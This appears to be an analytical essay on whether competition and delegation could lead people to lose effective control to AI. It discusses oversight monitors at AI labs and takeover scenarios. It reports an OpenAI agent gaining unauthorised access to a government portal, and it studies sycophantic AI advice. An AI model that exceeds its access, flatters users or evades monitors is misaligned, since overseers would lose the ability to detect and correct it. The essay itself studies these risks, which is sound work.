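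Military competition could either push humans out of control or help keep them in it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that an arms race gives countries strong reasons to want speed, efficiency and lethality. Commanders will conclude that AI systems should replace human operators, and a country that doesn't adopt them may look irresponsible. As the systems take over, operations become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. This is much like the example of the twenty leaders, because the army that automates gets the advantage while every country bears the added risk of an accidental war. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might therefore insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. The leaders in the example would want the same thing, since each of them loses whenever another hands control to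 AI.

Nuclear launch decisions are more like boardroom decisions. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer whose job was to notify the leadership, didn't trust the system and declared a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. A country that replaced Petrov with software might respond faster, but if a software error led it to launch, the other side's retaliation would destroy it too. It therefore has a selfish reason to keep a human in that role, whatever its rivals do. That reason weakens if its leaders fear that waiting for a human would leave them unable to respond.

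### Replacing workers and replacing owners

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, gave Greenblatt a commercial example. One company employs a human for $5,000 a month and spends another $5,000 on five automated workers. A second company spends all $10,000 on ten automated workers. Segerie expected investors to choose the second company, which could cut its prices, put its profits into more automated workers and drive the first into bankruptcy. If the human does as much as one automated worker, the first company pays two-thirds more for each unit of work every month. Segerie thought the first company would struggle to compete even if alignment were solved and its people listened to their AI advisers.

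Greenblatt accepts that mass unemployment is possible, but replacing a company's workers with AI doesn't change who owns it. The second company has no human employees, but its shareholders can still be human, collect the profits and replace the management. They could even use some of the profits to support the people who lost their jobs.

The reply succeeds against the example as Segerie gave it. Labor costs grow with the amount of work, but a company needs only one board, however large it gets. If the delivery company's nine directors each earned $5,000 a month, their pay would total $45,000 a month, which hardly matters to a company that spends $100 million a month on AI. Waiting for them to decide could still be expensive, but that is Krueger's argument about speed, which doesn't depend on Segerie's prices.

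Segerie accepted that some humans might keep control, then applied his reasoning to countries. A country that spends heavily on a basic income for its people might lose to one that spends everything on power. On Greenblatt's figures, feeding everyone would handicap a country only slightly, but keeping everyone comfortable would handicap it a lot. In this version, the citizens who depend on the payments are more at risk than the people who decide whether to make them.

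Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had already described how owners could lose out as well. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines competing technology firms selling software that helps managers run their companies and turns out to do almost all of the managers' work. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces staff at every level, including chief executives. The automated companies, which Critch calls a "production web", trade more and more with one another in materials, construction, manufacturing and energy, until together they can operate without anyone else.

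Each company in the web pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by imitating human executives. At first people benefit greatly from the web, but boards and regulators find the companies' decisions ever harder to follow. By the time people are sure the web isn't serving their long-term interests, it is too well defended and too closely tied to their basic needs for them to stop it. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and farmland. If one company in this story refuses to automate, another takes its place, so Critch thinks the process matters more than the character of any company.

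Christiano answered that the AI systems in such a story can't be doing what their owners want. If each company's AI were aligned with its human shareholders, the people and systems in charge would see that things were going badly for humans and coordinate to avoid it. On this view, if the shareholders end up dead even though they had every opportunity to change course, someone failed to align the AI.

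His diagnosis fits much of Critch's story, because companies that imitate the ambitions of past executives aren't serving present shareholders. But a participant in the later discussion of gradual disempowerment pointed out that an AI system can faithfully serve a person's wish to avoid causing trouble, or to avoid thinking too hard about something, and the person can still end up badly off. It also isn't enough for only some leaders to be wise. If half of them let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty against cutting back on oversight, and the other half think that's stupid, the competition continues.

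Christiano's answer also supports Greenblatt less than it first seems to. It relies on companies coordinating to save their shareholders, whereas Greenblatt claimed they wouldn't need to coordinate. In the example of the twenty leaders, perfectly aligned advisers could help arrange a deal, but without a deal every leader would still hand over control.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies already have to decide whether to accept safety restrictions that their competitors may not adopt. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

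Anthropic's official reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was blunter, telling *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

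The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They cover "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

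So Anthropic promises to wait when it has a large enough lead, or when everyone else is being careful too. It does not promise to wait in a close race against a careless rival, where Greenblatt's company B has the worst odds and a binding promise would most disadvantage the company that made it.

The decision shows that competition can make a company unwilling to commit to safety measures that would put it at a disadvantage. It doesn't show that competition would have ruined Anthropic, which admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A company that wanted more freedom could have given the same explanation. Anthropic's leaders also kept control of the company. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its rivals pose similar risks anyway, its policy requires explicit approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

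Defenders of the change noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, though he gave it credit for saying so in advance. He thinks breaking them makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. If he's right, competitive pressure has also made it harder to reach the agreements that could ease it.

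Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, made clearer that the company could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In October the company announced that it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

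Anthropic used its freedom to pause in November 2026, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, until January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to protect its models better against theft. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the delays costly and presented the six weeks as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. In Greenblatt's race, a six-week delay would reduce a company's chance of finishing first from 50% to 25%. Anthropic may believe its rivals are further behind than that, or it may think the safety work is worth the risk.

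Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained AI system to research future models. This wait applies to every generation, so the delays could add up. If the whole wait were lost time and competitors didn't wait too, Anthropic would be more than three months behind after seven generations.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, less than two weeks after the company listed on the stock market. This suggests that markets don't always punish safety costs immediately, but a single day's share price is weak evidence about how a delay affects a company over several years.

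Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also reward safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

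If this is true, better staff make up for part of what a company gives up for safety, and other companies end up making the same sacrifice. The mechanism probably works best for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can easily adopt. Candidates can see a delay of several months, but a rival that matches it gives up the chance to get ahead. The evidence also comes from the head of a company that benefits from being seen as responsible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

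Amodei wants legislation as well as good examples. He calls commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real", but he considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The legislation he wants would pace AI development and limit how fast AI systems improve their successors. Such a law would let Anthropic slow down without falling behind the other companies it covers.

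## Do the people at the top control the institutions they head?

A law binding every AI company would remove much of the competitive pressure to hand over control. It would help less if the people at the top already had little control, and Kulveit thinks this is often true even of chief executives and prime ministers.

In his exchange with Greenblatt, Kulveit said that leaders partly serve the logic of the institution, which for a state means keeping its power and for a corporation means growing. They also avoid doing anything terrible to the citizens or shareholders they nominally act for, pursue some wishes of their own, and respond to pressure from all sides. In exchange, they get some of the institution's power, money and status. Kulveit thinks leaders still matter, but that most of this bargaining is subconscious, so a chief executive who recommends yet another takeover may sincerely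 believe she wants it.

On his account, AI makes this worse because organisations, not individuals, build and use most AI systems. Suppose our delivery company trains its software on the company's targets, records and procedures. The software learns to expand the company because the company has always expanded. The chair may want to stop expanding and make the vans safer, but the software does what the organisation built it to do. So it seems odd to call it misaligned, yet it doesn't serve any person in the organisation. Kulveit's impression is that nobody seriously tries to align today's systems with individual people.

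Greenblatt concedes that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI system with something like a charity's mission. But he thinks the people who run organisations are too savvy to do that, since it would take away their own power. He also points out that a company's explicit purpose is to benefit its shareholders, who would not benefit if they ended up dead or powerless.

They could both be right about different decisions. A chair whose career depends on growth may go along with expansion for years without asking whether she wants it, and still vote against a charter that openly puts the software in charge of her. Greenblatt's argument works best when a loss of control comes up for a vote, and is weaker when control is lost through a long series of decisions that look like ordinary business.

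### The state or the president

The question Kulveit put to Davidson, whether the American government's AI systems should serve the state or the president, has no attractive answer.

Government officials who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to judge what they approve. Kulveit and his co-authors imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A minister who relies on the systems for all of this can still refuse to sign a bill, but she has no independent way to tell a good bill from a bad one. If everyone in government is in the same position, no human will have real power.

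If the systems serve the president personally, he no longer needs the tax inspectors, prosecutors and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to fight such a dictatorship. If they win, the government returns to using systems that serve the state.

Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' aims. He also asked why systems that served the state wouldn't pursue its formal aims, such as protecting its people.

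In his exchange with Greenblatt, Kulveit mocked a similar idea by imagining an AI adviser that politely confirms that people are losing control and that the government needs massive reform. The adviser then says it can't help destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and overseers loyal to the government are watching it, and offers some mental health advice instead.

The joke applies to an ordinary citizen who notices the problem and has to ask the state's own system for help. It applies less well to Davidson's officials if they take the warning seriously, because they may have the legal right to change the system. Davidson's second question is also hard for Kulveit to answer, because most democratic constitutions let elected officials change the law, and a system that faithfully served the constitution would help them do it. Kulveit's argument requires the systems to learn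 their aims from what states do in practice, such as protecting their own power. Systems could learn their aims from the constitution or from state practice, depending on who trains them and on what data.

A good civil servant obeys the lawful orders of whoever holds the office, even when an election changes who that is. AI systems could work the same way, with separate ones for the courts, the legislature and the ministries. In principle, this avoids having to choose between AI that serves the state in the abstract and AI that serves one leader. But somebody has to decide whether an order is lawful, and if judges, legislators and ministers all consult copies of the same model, the three branches will be separate only in name. Humans would have effective control only if some of them could overrule the systems on what the law says and knew enough to do it well.

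### Subordinates who know more than their bosses

The idea that subordinates can run an institution because they know more than its leaders is much older than AI. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that a political leader facing trained officials is an amateur facing experts. The officials know both their subject and what is in the files, and they protect this advantage by keeping secrets. Weber thought this was true whether the officials served a monarch, a parliament or the whole people. One of his examples is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees against serfdom had little effect because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

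This supports Kulveit, but Weber also thought that a bureaucracy would work for anyone who took control of it. An occupying army can replace a few people at the top and keep the other officials in their jobs. So officials can frustrate a leader without having aims of their own for the country, and the top positions are still worth controlling. To counter official secrecy, Weber wanted parliament to have the right to question officials and see their files.

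Shareholders have a similar problem with managers. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means concluded that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough stock to control the company. Those companies held 58% of the group's wealth. The largest shareholder in the American Telephone and Telegraph Company owned less than 1% of it. Most small shareholders either didn't vote or signed a form letting a committee vote for them. The managers picked the committee, so in practice they picked the directors who were meant to supervise them.

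These shareholders had a financial reason not to investigate their companies' managers. Someone who owned a ten-thousandth of a company would have paid the full cost of an investigation and received a ten-thousandth of the benefit. Greenblatt expects shareholders to vote selfishly for their own power, but for a small shareholder the selfish choice may be not to bother. His argument is more convincing for large shareholders.

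The owners in Berle and Means's study lost control to other people but kept receiving dividends, and an investor who bought enough shares could still remove the managers. The study shows that owners can lose effective control without losing their property. That is weaker than Kulveit's claim that there may be no human left in charge.

### A board that always says yes

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain how this happens inside an organisation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about the options often does best to accept her subordinate's proposal. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss could legally say no at any time.

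A simplified version of their model applies to the delivery company. Each quarter, the board has to choose among many possible plans. The board's favourite would be worth 10 units to the directors, and doing nothing would be worth 0. Most of the other plans would ruin the company, so choosing one at random would be much worse than doing nothing. The software knows what every plan is worth and recommends the one it prefers. The directors can learn what the plans are worth for themselves, but studying them takes effort.

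| | Software's plan is worth | Cost of studying | Result if the board studies | Result if it approves unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Better software | 9 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Twenty years later | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

At first the board studies the plans, picks its own favourite and ends up with 10 − 2 = 8 units. Then the software improves, and its recommendation is worth 9. Checking now leaves the directors one unit worse off, so they stop and approve everything. More generally, studying is worthwhile only if it uses up fewer units than the board gains by choosing its own favourite over the software's, so the board has less reason to check as the software serves it better.

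Davidson would say that the directors are right to stop checking, and in the second row they are. They also keep effective control, since they can study the plans again whenever they like, using 2 units. But after twenty years nobody remembers how the business works, so studying the plans takes 8 units. The software's aims have also drifted, and the plan it recommends is worth only 3 to the directors. They still do best by approving it, even though they would get 10 from their own favourite if they could identify it without studying the plans. They would prefer to do nothing only if the recommended plan were worth less than 0, and they might not know when that happened.

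In this example, no director votes against her own interests, and the software never seizes power. The board could have prevented the outcome by studying one plan a year to stay in practice, losing one unit each time. Directors who care about keeping control would have a selfish reason to do this if they understood that studying plans would become harder.

Another obstacle is that the nine directors share the benefit of studying. In the first row, studying improves the board's choice by 4 units, or about 0.44 for each director. If one director has to do all the work, which takes effort worth 2 units, each will prefer to leave it to someone else. This is a collective action problem inside a single boardroom, where Greenblatt's argument otherwise works well. Nine people who meet regularly can easily solve it by paying one of them to do the reading, but thousands of scattered shareholders would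 find that much harder.

Aghion and Tirole also say that subordinates have more real authority when their boss has too many of them to supervise properly, or when a decision is too urgent to wait for her. Fast AI systems would create both conditions.

### When the subordinate is software

A human official usually wants something for himself, such as a larger department or an easier life, but an AI system might not. If it were perfectly aligned with the directors, its preferred plan would also be theirs, and they would lose nothing by approving it unread. That would remove the main danger in Weber's account. But the directors would also have no immediate reason to keep the skills they'd need if the system changed, and they might have trouble confirming that it was perfectly aligned.

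In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good plans, so the boss may do better by leaving him alone. Software would probably work just as hard on its next plan even if the board overruled it every quarter, which would remove one of the usual reasons to delegate.

People can also inspect software in ways that would be impossible with an official. A company can make an exact copy of an AI system, give the copy a fictional order and see whether it obeys, which Frederick the Great couldn't do with a minister. It can also record everything the system writes and use a second system to check the first. Suppose this reduced the effort of studying a plan from 2 units to 0.5. In the second row of the table, a board that studied the plans would then get 9.5 units, more than the 9 it gets by approving them unread. The personal AI representatives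 that Greenblatt expects powerful people to have might therefore restore the directors' real authority.

A director who can't judge the company's software may not be able to judge her AI adviser either. If the adviser is a copy of the software, it will probably make the same mistakes. She'd be safer with several advisers from different developers, because she could at least investigate the points where they disagree. A government faces a similar problem if it replaces ten thousand human officials with copies of one model. A few of the officials would object to a bad order, but the copies might all accept it.

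The largest practical difference is speed. An AI system can do more in an hour than a person could read in a year, so people can directly check only a small part of its work. This is already true at AI companies.

### Who leads the research at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and monitors the work, and the AI does most of the task.

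Claude led less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In more than 90% of the work, AI either collaborated with humans or led. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic calculated these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that AI developers have no standard method for calculating such figures, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The exact percentage is therefore somewhat uncertain, but such a large rise in six months probably reflects a real change.

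The index measures who does the work, but effective control depends on who sets the aims and can stop the work. When Claude leads a task, a person still writes the prompt and supervises. That person might understand the results well, like the board in the first row of the table, or might approve them because checking is too much trouble. A rise from 1% to 26% could occur in either case.

According to Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction) were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. They made over a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about 21,000 decisions, or one in 47,000. For people to spend ten seconds reviewing each decision instead, Anthropic would have needed more than 17,000 full-time reviewers.

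A second automated system looks at what the agents have already done. Each week it flags around 100,000 transcripts, or one or two in every thousand, for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach humans. Humans therefore receive roughly one in every one or two million transcripts through this process. Anthropic's researchers also see a lot of what their own agents produce, so people check much more than these 50 cases.

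People can still have effective control under this arrangement. They decide what the monitors check for, and they can change the rules or turn the agents off. But they depend on the monitors' reports to know when to do so. If the monitors miss some kind of misconduct, people may not find out until it causes damage elsewhere.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. That is mildly reassuring, because reviewers who approved everything without checking wouldn't slow the work down. But it also gives Anthropic a growing reason to review less, since each hour of review now delays more work.

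The directors of a company can check some things without understanding the research, such as where the computing power goes. During a week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these conservative estimates and notes that some safety research needs people more than computers. A board that had asked for 20% could see that it wasn't getting it. People outside the company can't tell from these numbers whether its leaders got the share they wanted.

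### What outsiders could check

In November, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment measures how much AI speeds up the research, so it doesn't update the 26% figure. METR's central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

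In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If he's right, Anthropic's leaders can still ask researchers who understand the most important work. Epoch AI also found limits when it tried six models on its own staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

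Anthropic let METR see sensitive internal data and interview its staff, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. Anthropic may well have had a good reason, but the effect resembles that of Weber's official secrets. Prospective shareholders can't see much of the best evidence about how quickly the company's main activity is changing.

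Full access didn't settle everything either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This matters because Anthropic reaches one of its own safety thresholds when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI doing AI research is a plausible cause.

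Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she hadn't seen the unredacted report. If a company and a well-informed reader disagree about whether the company has met its own threshold, its directors may also find it hard to know when their rules apply.

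Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators will verify its safety practices and report incidents. This is close to the right of inquiry that Weber wanted for parliament, except that the company is granting it voluntarily. Directors could use the evaluators' reports to check what managers and AI systems tell them, as long as the evaluators don't rely on the same systems.

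### OpenAI's priorities and an Australian portal

OpenAI says more directly that "people still set our research priorities". In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

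If that's accurate, people at OpenAI hold an important part of effective control because they choose the aims. But a research director might choose her priorities from a list that an AI system prepared, using results that only AI systems had checked. She'd be setting priorities in the same sense that the delivery company's board sets its quarterly plan. OpenAI's statement doesn't rule this out, and it covers only the aims. Effective control also requires people to know what the systems are doing and be able to stop them.

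In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI didn't learn of this until August, so for at least a month its leaders couldn't respond, however much formal power they had. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening failed at sensing.

People could still have been setting OpenAI's research priorities throughout that time. The incident doesn't suggest that the agent or anything else had taken over the company's aims, and in that respect it is more like Air Canada's trouble with its chatbot than a board losing control of its company. But it does undermine Greenblatt's expectation that powerful people will notice a loss of control in time to vote against it. They would need somebody to tell them, and OpenAI's leaders went weeks without knowing that one of their agents had entered a government's computer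 system.

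## Would power-holders see the loss coming and want to prevent it?

Power-holders don't need to spot every danger themselves if, as Greenblatt expects, they ask AI advisers how an arrangement would affect them. A director could ask any capable AI, not just a personal AI representative, as long as it didn't deliberately give her bad advice or stop trying without telling her. This advice might even offset the knowledge advantage that officials and managers have over their bosses. Greenblatt made an exception for problems that people can only solve together, which good advice to each person might not fix.

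Greenblatt had written that "we" would ask for this advice, and Kulveit asked who "we" meant. Kulveit also thought the idea of an AI system that was both wise and aligned with a single person was incoherent. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explained more fully why wisdom and alignment with one person might conflict.

### Byrnes's law of conservation of wisdom

Byrnes was undecided. He was partly optimistic, agreeing with Greenblatt that someone who hears a bad prediction will ask what she can do about it, and that the AI will tell her. But he also proposed a pessimistic "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI system that satisfies their preferences won't create any.

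Suppose the chair of the delivery company wants to expand quickly this year and still be in charge in thirty years, but can't fully have both. Which she wants more will depend on whether her AI adviser talks mostly about revenue or mostly about the control she would give up. Because her preferences conflict, she could end up powerless even if the adviser followed them as well as anything could.

A developer could train an AI adviser to put a power-holder's considered wishes ahead of her passing ones. Byrnes thinks that would be good, but the wisdom would then come from the developer. People who aren't yet wise would still decide whether to build such a system and how to use it. Working out what someone would want after reflection is also philosophically difficult. A system built to make people wiser would be changing them on purpose, so it's not obvious that they would still be in control.

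Byrnes's objection is weaker when the question is simple. A director who asks whether she could still overrule the software under a new charter needs a factual answer and very little wisdom. She needs more wisdom if the answer is that she probably could for now, but that insisting on keeping this power will slow the company's growth.

A few well-advised people may not be enough to prevent a mistake when a group has to decide together. In one example from the discussion, a pandemic is starting, and half of a government's officials ask their AI systems how to avoid outlawing tests for the disease, while the other half ask how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassing themselves. Testing may well end up illegal anyway.

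When a critic asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today, Davidson suggested that the kind of loss matters. He found it more plausible that AI advisers would fail to warn people about a shrinking share of power, or a future much worse than it could have been, than about everyone dying.

### Would anyone sell a truthful adviser?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson describes how truthful AI could disappear even if companies knew how to build it. Customers like systems that flatter them, their decisions and their political side, and they dislike hard truths, even useful ones. Companies respond to what customers like now. Truthful systems might also make their developers look bad. So the developers stop offering them. Because they don't want to admit this even to themselves, their executives end up without truthful advice too. Governments want systems that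 justify their rivalry with other governments.

A smaller company could still adapt a model to tell the truth, but the big developers might refuse to supply the model. Even if some people got honest warnings, the rest might treat them as attacks.

Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but he doesn't consider it a major threat. AI systems have to be truthful about things people can check, and he thinks that honesty might carry over to everything else. Employees of AI companies have strong reasons to want truthful AI, and a company can keep a truthful model for itself whatever kind it sells. He also doubts that markets select against truth so strongly that no warning would get through.

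Davidson's best point is the one about private models, since the heads of AI companies are among these power-holders and could order such a model. The hope that honesty will carry over is weaker, because a board can check a sales forecast after three months but may only be able to confirm a warning about losing control once it has lost control. Davidson also imagines systems that become more accurate on checkable questions while playing down long-term risks.

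People do seem to like flattery from AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants trusted AI more, and were more inclined to use it again, when it agreed with them and affirmed what they already believed. This held across different scenarios and kinds of people.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

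The researchers define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. A Claude model graded each conversation on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

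| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | How often severe cases occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some users had already been harmed. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it, and about 1 in 5,600 contained signs, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted, that the user had acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the AI.

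Claude usually hadn't pushed these users into anything. They asked it "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and mostly accepted the answer.

The researchers also found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. According to Anthropic's summary, ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments against their own values. But people who had adopted false beliefs, and appeared to have acted on them, still rated the conversations favourably. Users who leave ratings aren't typical, and their ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences.

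Among the conversations that users rated, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude, its users or their rating habits had changed. Anthropic says sycophancy itself has declined from one generation of models to the next, which somewhat supports Davidson's view that companies won't simply sell more and more flattery.

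These results are weak evidence of how often AI misleads the leaders of institutions. The study covers consumers, many of whom asked about their private lives, whereas ministers and chief executives have staff, rivals and journalists to contradict them. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 3% on legal and government topics and 1.2% on business and finance. Greenblatt could fairly point out that Claude gave most people sound advice.

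Two of the findings could still matter for leaders. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, the most common subject was what other people thought or felt, which power-holders constantly have to judge about rivals and deputies. The more worrying finding is that, in the ratings, the users who acted on false beliefs were the ones who stayed satisfied. If the same is true of directors, one who wrongly believes she is still in charge may see no reason to replace her adviser.

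### A hundred years of power

Even a leader with perfect information might give up control later in exchange for more power now. In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Krueger imagined someone who reasons, "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", and accepts that her AI will then take over her domain and do as it pleases.

Davidson thought this assumed that the AI was misaligned, because otherwise a power-holder could leave her domain to a system that represented her interests. Krueger disagreed. He fears that people will knowingly build power-seeking systems and hand them power, even if they know how to build safer ones. He expects safe systems to perform much worse, so competition could stop people from using them.

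A self-interested person might accept this bargain because she values distant years less than near ones, since she may not live to enjoy them and may be impatient. Suppose her yearly chance of dying and her yearly impatience add up to a discount rate *r*. If she could keep the same power for as long as she lived, the years after the first hundred would make up a fraction e^(−100*r*) of its total value to her. The bargain is worth taking if it gives her enough extra power in the first century to make up for losing that fraction.

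| The chair of the delivery company | Yearly chance of dying | Yearly impatience | Value that lies beyond year 100 | Extra power needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 40 more years | 2.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expects 1,000 more years, patient | 0.1% | 0.5% | 55% | 122% |
| Expects 1,000 more years, impatient | 0.1% | 2.5% | 7% | 8% |

Suppose the bargain offers the chair 11% more power than she would have if humans stayed in charge. If she expects to live for 40 more years, she accepts, because she will almost certainly be dead before the AI takes over. If medicine improves so much that she expects to live another 1,000 years, she refuses if she is patient but still accepts if she is impatient.

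Davidson considers a similar trade, in which people raise their relative status by 5% for twenty years and accept a 1% higher chance of catastrophe afterwards. He expects most people to refuse, because they will know they could live for a very long time and because people with a wonderful life ahead should become more cautious. With the numbers in the table, the chair with 40 years left gains about 2.3% of the total value at stake and loses 0.5%, so she accepts. The patient chair with 1,000 years left gains 0.6% and loses 0.9%, so she refuses, as Davidson expects.

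A long life doesn't help the chair if competition forces her to accept the bargain. Krueger argues that every person who takes such a bargain puts pressure on the others, because they need power in the short term to have any in the long term. If a rival would drive her out within a year of refusing, even a patient chair should accept, since a century of power is better than a year of it. She may accept even though she knows exactly what she's giving up and badly wants to keep it.

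Davidson also describes leaders who have much less to lose. In his story, they stay alive while AI systems use the rest of the universe for things no human values. Someone who cares only about her own comfort has little reason to prevent this, however long she expects to live.

### When culture changes what people want

These calculations assume that the chair's preferences won't change. Kulveit complains that economists usually take preferences as given, although culture largely creates them. If AI systems produce most of the culture, he expects them to shape what people want, including people much richer than the AI systems. For example, he thinks anonymous social media accounts can influence Elon Musk's opinions, though he estimates that Musk is more than ten million times as wealthy as some of the people running them.

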